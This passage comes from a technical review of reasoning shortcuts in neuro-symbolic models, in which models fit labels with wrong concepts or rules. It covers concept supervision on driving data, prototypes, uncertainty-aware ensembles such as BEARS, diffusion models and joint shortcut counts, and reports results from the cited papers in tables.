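| Semantic Loss | products | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Semantic Loss | both | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | sums | 67.4 | 0.0 |
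| Logic Tensor Networks | products | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | both | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The concept scores largely match the theory. With products alone, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never recognised a 2, and both scored a little over three-quarters. The label scores for sums were about two-thirds, which is what a model would get if it always missed one of the three sums. Those models probably had not found a complete shortcut.

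With both sets of labels, all three systems reached the only solution that fits. This was not guaranteed, since annotating 4 and 9 in the even and odd sums also left only one solution, but training usually missed it.

MNIST-AddMul shows that a well-chosen second task can work, but its designers knew which digits the images contained. According to the survey, designing such tasks is an open problem. A program could generate candidate tasks and count the shortcuts that each one leaves. This would be slow, and counting shortcuts always requires knowing which concept combinations occur in the data.

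### The cost in the driving task

BDD-OIA has annotations for all 21 concepts in each of its roughly 16,000 training frames, or about 340,000 annotations in total. Marconato and colleagues used them to test how much concept supervision helps DeepProbLog. They also trained an extractor on the annotations alone and used DeepProbLog to derive the labels from the extractor's output. The last row is CBM-AUC, an earlier model that uses the annotations but replaces the rules with a learned linear layer and adds some unnamed concepts. The scores are average F1 in percent.

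| Training | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, labels and annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog, labels, annotations and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Annotations only, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points, to only about 60%. Training on the annotations alone did no better, so the remaining errors come less from shortcuts than from concepts that are hard to recognise or annotations that are wrong.

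The label score fell by about three points. It would not have fallen if the network could recognise every concept and the annotations agreed with the rules. In practice, the rules turn mistakes about concepts into mistakes about labels. A network trained without annotations can avoid some of these mistakes by using its concept outputs for whatever helps to predict the label. Annotations prevent this by fixing what those outputs mean. CBM-AUC largely avoids the drop in label score, probably because its learned layer and extra concepts give it other ways to reach the right label, but it doesn't guarantee that its decisions obey the traffic rules.

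Poor annotations caused a further problem for left turns. The rules allow the model to predict "left" only if it finds a reason to turn, such as a left-turn lane or a green light for turning left. In many frames labelled "left", the annotators had marked the required concepts as absent, so no prediction could satisfy both the annotation and the label. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict that these concepts were absent, so its concepts for left turns remained collapsed even with full supervision.

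Developers could reduce manual labelling by annotating only the images whose concepts their model predicts with the least confidence, or by using annotations from a pretrained vision model, though these add errors.

### Prototypes

A few annotations can have little effect if training on thousands of unannotated images steers the network towards a shortcut. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) try to increase the effect of each annotation by classifying images according to their similarity to labelled examples.

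Their network turns an image x into an embedding, a list of numbers f(x) that can be treated as a point in space. The prototype m_c of a concept value c is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability of c then depends on the squared distance from the image to each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − m_k‖²), summed over all values k

For example, suppose an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and the other prototypes are far away. The probability of 4 is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Each set of mutually exclusive values has its own network, so an object's possible shapes share one network and its possible colours share another. During training, the rules apply to these probabilities in the usual way. If there are spare labelled examples, the network also learns to classify them correctly.

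Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that, unlike in a standard network, each training step takes into account how close an image is to every prototype. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because multiplying out the squared distances turns the formula into an ordinary softmax layer, the usual last layer of a classifier, with weights 2m_c and offsets −‖m_c‖². Such a layer also favours values that are already likely. The important difference is that in a standard network training can set the final weights freely, whereas here the labelled examples determine them. To read 4 as 9, the network would have to place most 4s near the labelled 9 but the labelled 4 somewhere else.

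The theoretical guarantee rules this out by assuming that all images with the same concept value lie closest to the same prototype, and that images with different values lie closest to different prototypes. One labelled image per value is then enough to identify which value each cluster represents. Under this assumption, labelling a single 4 removes as many shortcuts as labelling every 4 in the training data.

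The assumption that clusters are separate matters a lot because it also rules out merging concepts. In the toy addition task, labelling only the 4 would leave one shortcut, the swap of 2 and 3, instead of five. But the network learns the embedding during training, so a developer can't confirm beforehand that the clusters will be separate. According to the survey, some concepts may not form clear clusters or have representative examples.

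### How well prototypes work

Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image of each of the ten digits, nine Kandinsky examples, and 126 BDD-OIA frames, which were less than 1% of the BDD-OIA training set. They compared systems that used prototypes with ordinary systems that had no concept labels and with systems pretrained on the same labelled examples. For digits and shapes, the pretraining data also included more than 150 altered copies of those examples. The table gives concept F1 scores in percent.

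| Task | System | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kandinsky | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kandinsky | Semantic Loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kandinsky | Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

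Half of the training pairs in the even and odd sums contain a 4 or a 9, so labelling all of those digits takes more than 3,000 annotations. Even with these, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks needed an entropy term to learn from them. With prototypes, ten labelled images were enough. The Semantic Loss also reached 98%, although no combination of the earlier remedies had raised it above 62%.

On the Kandinsky task, pretraining worked almost as well, so most of the improvement came from having labelled examples at all. The shapes vary little in appearance, so even a few examples help a lot.

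Prototype models were also more reliable with large amounts of unannotated data. In the digit task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia varied the share of unannotated data from 10% to 100%, and ordinary networks given the same labelled examples produced unstable results. On BDD-OIA, adding unannotated data made the ordinary model's concepts worse, but not the prototype model's.

In the Kandinsky task, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept value was unlabelled, and to 42% when two were. The method places the prototype for an unlabelled value at random near the average of the known ones. If the clustering assumption had held, two labelled shapes would have identified the third by elimination.

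The driving result is much weaker than the others. The concept score doubled from 8% to 16%, but both scores varied by about 14 points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The baseline is far below the 39% in the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Concept collapse fell from 82% to 35%, so the model used many more of the available concept values, but it usually assigned them to the wrong scenes. The survey lists both prototypes and concept supervision as failing to prevent shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Scenes that share a concept such as "road clear" may not form clusters, because they range from an empty motorway to a quiet side street.

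## Can a model tell which of its concepts are unreliable?

On BDD-OIA, neither annotations nor prototypes gave a model reliable concepts. When a developer can't remove the shortcuts, it still helps to know which concepts they affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* calls a model aware if it is confident about the concepts that the training labels determine and unsure about the rest. The model's label predictions must also stay accurate, and it must not need expensive annotations.

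Given a scene with a lone pedestrian, an aware version of the merged driving model might split its probability evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only". It would still stop, but an engineer who wanted to reuse its concepts in an ambulance would see that they are unreliable. In the *BEARS* illustration, the aware model remains certain about green lights, though strictly it should be unsure about those too, since the rule ignores them.

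*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) defines the confusion set of a true combination of concepts as all the combinations that the fitting concept maps turn it into. Three maps fit the sums in MNIST-Half (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), and they read the pair (2, 3) as (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). Ideally, according to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, a model spreads probability evenly over the confusion set, so each of these pairs would get one third. The confusion set of (0, 1) contains only (0, 1), so the model should be certain of that pair.

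### Why training produces confident mistakes

Mixtures of shortcuts fit the labels as well as any single shortcut, so a model doesn't fit the labels better by being falsely confident. The false confidence comes from the form of the network and how training proceeds.

Most extractors treat concepts as independent given the input, so they can't represent every mixture of concept assignments. To fit a "stop" label perfectly, a driving model with this assumption must be certain there is a red light or certain there is a pedestrian. Otherwise, it would give some probability to neither being present. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that independence biases models towards deterministic solutions like these in general.

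A network with a separate output for every combination could keep its probability spread across those that fit a label, but training still favours whichever is ahead. Suppose the network gives "red light only" a probability of 0.5, "pedestrian only" 0.3 and an empty road 0.2. A "stop" label raises the raw score of each combination that fits it in proportion to its current probability, so "red light only" gains more than "pedestrian only" and its lead grows. A small difference at random initialisation can therefore make the network strongly favour one combination.

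### An ensemble that has to disagree

BEARS trains several concept extractors one after another and averages them. The first learns from the labels in the usual way. Each later member, number t, maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄_t(c | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x))

where p̄_t is the average of the concept probabilities of the first t members, including the new one. The first term rewards correct labels. The KL term rewards concepts that differ from the average, and the entropy term H rewards the new member for being unsure itself. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the three.

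Suppose the first member reads every "stop" scene as "red light only". If the second member does the same, its KL term is 0. If it reads them all as "pedestrian only", the labels are still right, but its KL term reaches ln 2, the maximum for two members, and the average gives each reading a probability of one half. On an empty road, the members can't disagree without getting the label wrong, so the average stays certain.

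In theory, an ensemble may need one member for every fitting map to reach the highest possible uncertainty. The experiments used five members, or 20 for BDD-OIA. The digit tasks needed no entropy term. If the weights are too small, the members drift towards the same shortcut, and if the weights are too large, the members differ but predict the labels less well.

*BEARS* compares the method with four standard ways of reducing overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout averages one network's predictions over several runs, each with different parts randomly switched off. The Laplace approximation averages predictions over small changes to a trained network's weights. Probabilistic concept bottlenecks predict a normal distribution for each concept. The fourth is the plain ensemble. The table gives the calibration error for concepts, in percent.

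| Method | MNIST-Half: DeepProbLog | MNIST-Half: Semantic Loss | MNIST-Half: Logic Tensor Networks | BDD-OIA: DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 71 | 70 | 84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69 | 70 | 69 | 83 |
| Laplace approximation | 65 | 59 | 55 | 85 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 64 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Plain ensemble | 64 | 64 | 69 | 79 |
| BEARS | 37 | 38 | 36 | 58 |

Dropout and the Laplace approximation explore networks close to a single trained one, and the other shortcuts probably lie far from it. The figures are best used to compare methods, because they don't match the reported accuracies. These models read 43% of the digits correctly, so they could be overconfident by at most 57 points.

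Label accuracy hardly changed on MNIST-Half, and on BDD-OIA the label score fell only from 72% to 70%. On the even and odd sums, DeepProbLog's label accuracy rose from 71% to 93%. The labels became less well calibrated on familiar pairs of digits, with DeepProbLog's calibration error on MNIST-Half rising from 2% to 9%. On new pairs, where nearly all of DeepProbLog's sums are wrong, its calibration error fell from 92% to 39%. The Semantic Loss's error fell less, from 95% to 75%.

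Training takes longer with each member. By the fifth, a batch took about seven times as long as with plain DeepProbLog.

### Choosing what to annotate

If a model is most uncertain where its concepts are unreliable, annotators can use that uncertainty to find the images where a label helps most. *BEARS* tests this on the Kandinsky task, where DeepProbLog classifies the shape and colour of each object. The experimenters first annotated ten red squares. They then repeatedly selected the ten objects with the highest entropy in their predicted shape and colour, revealed both labels, and trained the model again.

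When BEARS supplied the entropies, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 of the roughly 36,000 objects in the training set had been annotated. With DeepProbLog's own entropies, it levelled off at around 75%, no better than with objects picked at random. All three models had high label accuracy throughout, so the difference could not be detected from label accuracy.

### Why independent concepts can't express the doubt

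An extractor that treats concepts as independent can't become aware of most shortcuts, however long it trains. The simplest example is the XOR of two handwritten bits. If the same extractor reads both images, the only shortcut is to flip both bits. For a pair of images showing (1, 0), an aware model should therefore assign probability one half to each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is impossible if it treats the bits as independent.

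An independent extractor can do this only by giving each bit a probability of one half. The probabilities multiply, so each of the four pairs gets a probability of one quarter, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label. The probability of the right label therefore drops from 1 to one half.

No other choice of probabilities helps. If a and b are the probabilities that the two images show a 1, a perfect label requires

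ab = 0 and (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0

so one of them must be 0 and the other 1. The extractor has to commit itself, and the labels give it no reason to commit to the right answer. Van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 such models. All of them learned the labels, but 11 learned the swapped digits and 9 the correct ones.

Their general theorem covers any number of yes-or-no concepts. An independent extractor can spread its probability over a whole confusion set only if that set fixes some concepts and leaves all the others free. In the driving task, an unrestricted extractor can confuse "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both". This set fails the condition because no concept has the same value in all three combinations, and leaving both concepts free would also allow "neither". The condition would hold if the labels depended only on red lights, because the extractor could then give every pedestrian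 a probability of one half. Representing every possible weighting of the shortcuts requires a stricter condition, that each confusion set contains at most two combinations and that these differ in a single concept.

BEARS avoids this problem even though each of its members treats the concepts as independent. It averages the probabilities of whole combinations, so if one member predicts (1, 0) and another predicts (0, 1), the average gives (1, 1) no probability. Averaging each concept's probabilities separately and then multiplying the averages would bring the problem back.

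The obstacle also depends on how people write the rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) objects that independence is a modelling choice and that DeepProbLog programs can express dependent concepts through a shared cause. For XOR, a programmer could add a hidden coin that decides whether to keep both bits or flip both. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that such additions work but point out that the standard benchmarks fix the program and don't include them.

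### More expressive extractors

An extractor that can represent uncertainty between concepts may still not learn to do so. Van Krieken and colleagues tested two expressive designs. The joint extractor takes both images as input and has one output for each of the four possible digit pairs. The sequential extractor predicts the first digit, then uses it to help predict the second. They trained each with the ordinary label loss and with a loss that encourages the network to assign equal probability to every pair that entails the label.

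They also used a task that has no shortcuts for a shared reader and whose label singles out the pair (1, 1). Faronius and Dos Martires had used this task in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) to argue that independent extractors do well and expressive ones do not. All figures are percentages.

| Extractor and loss | XOR: concept calibration error | No shortcuts: concept accuracy | No shortcuts: concept calibration error |
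|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Joint, ordinary | 45.0 | 69.3 | 29.7 |
| Joint, equal probabilities | 6.6 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
| Sequential, ordinary | 55.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Sequential, equal probabilities | 10.2 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

With the ordinary loss, the expressive extractors are as overconfident on XOR as the independent one, or nearly so. The new loss corrects this in the expressive extractors but doesn't help the independent one, which gets only 51% of the XOR labels right when trained with it.

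Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed expressive model can handle both tasks. The table supports this only in part, because the sequential extractor needs a different loss for each task. The equal-probabilities loss lowers its concept accuracy by 11 points on the task without shortcuts, likely because this loss spreads probability over every combination that entails the label, while the ideal spreads it only over the confusion set. The two sets are the same on XOR. In the other task, three pairs share a label even though the data as a whole determine the digits, so the loss makes the model uncertain about digits it could have identified correctly.

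### Filling in the concepts step by step

In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues keep the convenient independence assumption but apply it only within small steps. Their extractor starts with every concept masked, meaning its value is unknown. At each step, the network uses the image and the concepts already filled in to predict the remaining ones independently of each other, then keeps some of these predictions.

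For an XOR pair with the label 1, the network might first sample the left bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely. In the next step, it takes that bit as input and fills in the opposite value on the right. Over many runs, half of the results are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). If the network filled in both bits in the same step, each of the four possible pairs would again appear a quarter of the time.

Nobody has annotated the concepts, so the training procedure has to supply its own examples. It draws a combination from the model's current predictions, restricted to those that entail the recorded label. It then masks part of the combination and trains the network in three ways:

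- to restore the masked concepts
- to give the right label from the partly masked combination
- to keep the drawn combinations varied, through an entropy term

To classify a new image, the model draws many combinations, derives a label from each, and returns the most frequent label.

The next table compares the method with BEARS built on DeepProbLog. For the digit tasks, the diffusion model's results are from the version that measures entropy only over combinations consistent with the label.

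| Task | Measure (%) | BEARS | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Concept accuracy | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| MNIST-Half | Concept calibration error | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-Half, new pairs | Label accuracy | 6.3 | 28.3 |
| Even and odd sums | Concept accuracy | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| Even and odd sums | Concept calibration error | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | Concept F1 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| BDD-OIA | Concept calibration error | 16.0 | 18.9 |

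The calibration gains on digits are large, but they depend on the entropy term. A simpler version that ignores the label when measuring entropy had a calibration error of 38% on MNIST-Half, no better than BEARS. The higher concept accuracy can't come from the labels, which fit all three readings of those digits equally well. Something in the network or its training must have favoured the right reading, and it may not do so elsewhere. On the real driving images, BEARS was slightly better calibrated, so Marconato and colleagues overstate the result a little when they say in their survey that diffusion matches or improves on BEARS.

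A diffusion model needs only one network and can handle very large problems. In one test, the model had to infer from an image how hard each of 900 map squares was to cross, then find the easiest route. It found 97% of the routes, compared with 81% for the best of the three earlier approximate neuro-symbolic systems tested.

This approach makes training more delicate. Van Krieken and colleagues found that the weights of the three loss terms were critical, and they could only approximate the entropy term, with a known bias. The better version of that term requires rules that compile into a circuit of manageable size. Without such a circuit, training relies on labels that split into parts, such as the squares of a route, so that the network can still learn from a partly correct guess.

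### What doubt costs and what it misses

Awareness doesn't correct any concepts. An aware XOR model outputs both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as possible digits, and choosing between them requires an annotated digit or other outside information. An aware model may even miss correct concepts that an ordinary model would have learned by luck. Nine of the 20 independent XOR models learned the correct concepts this way.

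*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* retested BEARS by comparing three-member ensembles with single networks. On the six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the ensemble cut the calibration error from 33% to 18%, but the concept score fell from 33% to 29%. On MNIST-Half, the error fell from 23% to 12% and the concept score rose by less than three points. On a task with logical formulas over three bits, both measures got worse, with the error rising from 14% to 18% and the concept score falling from 73% to 52%. Single networks varied widely on that task, so some had probably found nearly correct concepts, and the KL term would reward later members for moving away from them.

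*Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) adds both methods to a system that takes its rules from an ontology, a formal hierarchy of terms. The paper concludes that BEARS is better for accuracy and diffusion for calibration. In one test, the model received two digits, the rule that the second was two higher than the first (starting again at 0 after 9), and partial facts such as "odd" or "prime". The plain system identified 96% of the digits, BEARS 89%, and the better diffusion version 63%. On pictures of pizzas with unfamiliar combinations of toppings, however, a diffusion model was the most accurate, at 72% against 69% for BEARS.

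An ensemble can also be overconfident, because its average does not reflect shortcuts that none of its members learned. The 20 members used for BDD-OIA can represent only a tiny fraction of the maps that fit that task.

Even on MNIST-Half, with five members and only three fitting maps, the BEARS ensembles seem not to have ranked the correct reading highest for most digits. They read 39% of the digits in new pairs correctly. Zeros and ones, which every fitting map reads correctly, make up 14 of the 36 digits in those pairs, which is also 39%. The averaged model must therefore have misread almost every 2, 3 and 4, although its lower confidence was a useful warning.

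## What happens when the rules are learned along with the concepts?

For many tasks, nobody has a complete set of rules to give the model, so developers let it learn the rules from the same labels as the concepts. The model can then learn wrong concepts that don't fit the correct rules, because it can also learn wrong rules that turn those concepts into the right labels.

### Models that learn their own rules

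A concept bottleneck model predicts a short list of concepts from the input and derives the label from those concepts alone. The second step is simple enough for a person to read, typically a linear layer with a weight for each concept-label pair. Some versions train on concept annotations, while others learn only from labels, so their concepts are at first unnamed outputs.

Deep Symbolic Learning learns an explicit truth table instead, with one entry for each combination of concept values. For the sum of two digits, the table has 100 entries, and training fills them in while the network learns to tell the digits apart.

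SATNet, the Sudoku system whose success with images depended on leaked digit labels, also learned its rules. It learns a set of logical conditions and looks for the answer that satisfies as many of them as possible. Chang and colleagues found that the leak had in effect split the training into two stages. A classifier first learned to read the digits from the leaked labels, and SATNet then learned Sudoku from the classifier's output. Without the leak, SATNet failed even on easy grounding tasks unless it was properly configured. Its results for puzzles written as symbols are still valid.

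Topan and colleagues added a pre-training stage, which restored the system's full accuracy in a harder set-up that rules out leaks. A further "proofreading" step improved its performance.

Once the leak was removed, SATNet's failure was visible in its wrong answers, but a model can also learn wrong concepts and wrong rules that together give the right answers.

### Errors that cancel out

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data contain every pair of digits except those with an even digit on the left and an odd one on the right.

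The model can fit these data by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtracting the right-hand value from the left-hand one.

| Left digit | Right digit | Predicted concepts | Learned rule: left minus right | Correct label (1 = odd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | Odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

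The concepts and the rule are both wrong, but the model makes no errors until it is given an even digit followed by an odd one. If people had supplied the correct rule, reading digits as 0 or 1 would still be a reasoning shortcut, but the model would get the missing pairs right because 0 + 1 is odd.

The rules can also be wrong even when the concepts are right. A model that reads every digit correctly still has 25 table entries for digit pairs missing from its training data. Each entry can be "odd" or "even", so 2²⁵, or about 34 million, tables fit the data, and only one is correct.

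### Harmless renaming

A model that learns its own rules need not use the symbol 4 for the digit 4. One bottleneck model that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on digit sums used the symbol 0 for the digit 4 and the symbol 1 for the digit 3. Its learned table gave 7 as the sum of 0 and 1. The table is ordinary addition with the digits renamed, so it gives the right sum for every pair.

To separate such renamings from real errors, Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if its concept map α and its learned rule β satisfy

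α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

where β* is the correct rule, P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept separately without merging any. The learned rule thus undoes the renaming before it applies the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair of concepts and rules that fits the training labels perfectly.

Under this definition, the swapped driving model no longer has a shortcut. Its two outputs track red lights and pedestrians separately, and the rule treats them alike. If the outputs have no names yet, someone can look at a few images and name them correctly. The swap was dangerous in the ambulance only because the engineers had named the outputs in advance. The merged model still has a shortcut because no choice of names can separate pedestrians from red lights in its output.

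### Matching concepts to names

To name learned concepts, a developer needs some images with concept annotations. Bortolotti and colleagues calculate how strongly each output correlates with each annotated concept and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This recovers the right names if each output corresponds to exactly one concept.

The method fails when concepts have collapsed. Suppose a digit reader uses one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. The algorithm can pair the "even" symbol with only one digit, say 4, and the "odd" symbol with only one odd digit, so it has to assign the other eight digits to symbols the model never uses. Concept accuracy is then only about 20% and the macro F1 score about 7%. No other pairing would do better, because the model's output doesn't show which even or odd digit was in the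 image.

Collapse also distorts the score for the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues translate the true concepts into the model's symbols, apply the learned rules and compare the results with the correct labels. With a collapsed reader, most of the translated digits are symbols that never occurred in training, so the test mostly measures table entries that the model doesn't use. A low score doesn't prove that the rules are wrong for the symbols the model does use.

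### Counting joint shortcuts

With learned rules, the shortcut count covers pairs of a concept map and a rule, and it leaves out every harmless renaming instead of only the correct map:

number of deterministic joint shortcuts = (number of pairs with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support) − (number of renamings)

In the two-concept driving task, a learned rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each of the four predicted combinations. If it assigns "stop" to m of them, an unrestricted extractor can map each of the three true "stop" combinations to any of these m, and the empty road to any of the other 4 − m. That gives m³ × (4 − m) maps. Adding up over all possible rules gives

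4 × 3 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 27 = 216

fitting pairs, where the terms are for m = 1, 2 and 3. Eight of them are renamings, since the model can swap the two concepts or not and can exchange "yes" and "no" for either one. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts under the fixed rule.

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the program countrss to count joint shortcuts for the odd-or-even task with all pairs in the data. The table shows their counts, many of which are estimates.

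| Number of different digits | Shortcuts with fixed rules | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rule entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(The paper describes the second row as covering the digits 0 to 4, but a direct calculation gives 63 only for the four digits 0 to 3, and only if the model may also swap the left and right digits.)

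The huge numbers in the third column come mostly from rule entries that have no effect. With four digits, a reader that distinguishes only even from odd uses 4 of the 16 entries in the rule table. The other 12 can contain anything, which gives 4,096 versions of effectively the same model. The last column counts all such versions as one. By that measure, learning the rules multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16 for eight digits and barely changes it for three.

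### When the labels identify both parts

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem needs the same assumptions as the version for fixed rules, including extremality, which requires that spreading probability over concepts with different labels makes the prediction worse.

Digit addition meets the condition when the data contain every pair of digits and the same network processes each digit separately. If the network used the same symbol for 3 and 7, the learned rule would receive the same input for (3, 0) and (7, 0), which have different sums. The network must therefore give each digit its own symbol, and the training labels then determine all 100 entries of the rule table. The symbols can be assigned in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, all of them harmless.

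Learning the rules makes it much harder to ensure that an unrestricted extractor learns the intended concepts. If two yes-or-no concepts have a different label for each of their four combinations, fixed rules leave no shortcuts. With learned rules, the extractor can map the four combinations to the four possible output pairs in 24 ways, of which eight only rename the concepts and the other 16 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the first output gives the first concept correctly, but the second indicates whether the two concepts differ. The learned rule can still derive every label because the outputs contain all the information about both concepts. For the same reason, neither reconstruction nor any number of extra tasks can remove these shortcuts.

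Concept bottleneck models don't satisfy extremality in general. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that they do if, among other things, the final layer strongly favours one label for every combination of concepts. If the favoured label's weight exceeds every other by at least ln M, its probability is at least

1 / (1 + (L − 1)/M)

where L is the number of labels. For the 19 possible sums of two digits, M = 1,800 guarantees 99%. Nothing in ordinary training forces the weights into this form.

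### What the models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts, and on the odd-or-even task with all pairs in the data. Every model read each digit separately. DeepProbLog received the correct rules, and the others had to learn them. The self-explaining network uses a second neural network to compute a weight for each concept, which makes its rules more flexible. It also has a reconstruction term. The BEARS version trains several digit readers on top of one learned table. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and every measure except collapse is an F1 score.

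| Model | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts | Odd or even: collapse | Odd or even: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 99 | given | 99 | 43 | 36 | given |
| Concept bottleneck | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 66 | 54 |
| Self-explaining network | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 1 | 53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 80 | 52 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 80 | 50 |
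| The same with BEARS | 87 | 67 | 99 | 30 | 22 | 36 |

On addition, most models learned both good concepts and good rules, as the theorem predicts. On the odd-or-even task, both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning had a concept score of 7% and a collapse of 80%, so they used only two of their ten symbols. A reader that distinguishes only even from odd would get the same scores. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute these results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simplest solution that works.

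DeepProbLog also did badly on this task, although its rules were correct. With fixed rules, a shared reader fits the labels if it maps each digit to any digit of the same parity, or each digit to any digit of the opposite parity. There are 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 20 million, such maps.

A low shortcut count doesn't protect every architecture. The bottleneck model in the table has an extra entropy term. Without it, the model still got 98% of the sums right, but its concept score fell to 74% and its rule score to 37%, even though addition has no joint shortcuts. This is probably because the final layer can use intermediate probabilities. If the network responds to a 3 by splitting its probability evenly between two symbols, the layer can learn to treat that mixture as a code for 3. Extremality would prevent this.

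The results on more realistic images are also poor. On rendered scenes with two to four objects, three models predicted 99% of the labels correctly, but their concept scores were between 19% and 25%. The two that learned their rules scored 1% on rules, tested on 100 random combinations of concepts that may not have appeared in training. On the BDD-OIA dashcam images, a concept bottleneck model scored 62% for labels, 43% for concepts and 42% for rules. Its label score is so low that some of its errors probably come from failed training rather than reasoning shortcuts.

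### Remedies that failed

Bortolotti and colleagues added entropy maximisation, reconstruction and contrastive learning, separately and together, to the bottleneck model on the odd-or-even task. None of them improved the concepts or the rules, though contrastive learning reduced collapse.

Preventing collapse was not enough to make the model learn the right concepts. If the model gives each of the ten digits its own symbol, then in theory the labels determine the whole rule table, and the result is a harmless renaming. But the model can also use all ten symbols while sorting the images by something other than the digit, such as stroke thickness, as long as it keeps even and odd digits apart. Similarly, the self-explaining network had almost no collapse, but half of its concepts were wrong.

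Concept annotations improved the concepts, but they don't guarantee correct rules. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on the data without even-odd pairs and varied the supervision. "Rule supervision" means feeding true digits directly into the inference layer and training it to give the correct label. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, even-odd pairs | Rules, even-odd pairs |
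|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| None | Full | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Full | None | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Full | Full | 97 | 97 | 69 |

Without any supervision, the model got nearly all the new pairs wrong. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model must have learned a rule that, like subtraction, is systematically wrong on these pairs.

With full concept supervision, the network learns to read the digits, but its training data doesn't determine the rule for an even digit followed by an odd one. Similarly, in driving, if every training image with a pedestrian also shows a red light, a model that recognizes every concept correctly can still learn to stop only for red lights. It will then fail to stop for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights.

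Surprisingly, rule supervision alone made no difference to the new labels. If the reader outputs definite digits and the rule is correct, a model that gets 7 + 4 right must also get 4 + 7 right, because it reads the same two images and the order doesn't affect the sum. The network was probably using intermediate probabilities again, and rule supervision with definite digits doesn't constrain how the layer responds to them.

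With both kinds of supervision, the model predicted the new labels well, but its rule score was still only 69% and varied by 27 points between runs. The metric may exaggerate the remaining errors. All the new pairs have the label "odd", so if the rule gives "even" for just one of the 25 pairs, the F1 score for "even" is 0 and the macro average drops to about 49%.

Supervising everything defeats the purpose of learning the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest restricting which rules the model can learn, but they leave this to future work. In their example, a weak restriction would be enough. A developer who knows only that the order of the digits doesn't matter can build the rule table so that swapping its two inputs never changes the result. The model then can't learn subtraction, and it gives every even-odd pair the label it learned for the same digits in the opposite order.

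## Does logical consistency show that a capable AI means the right things?

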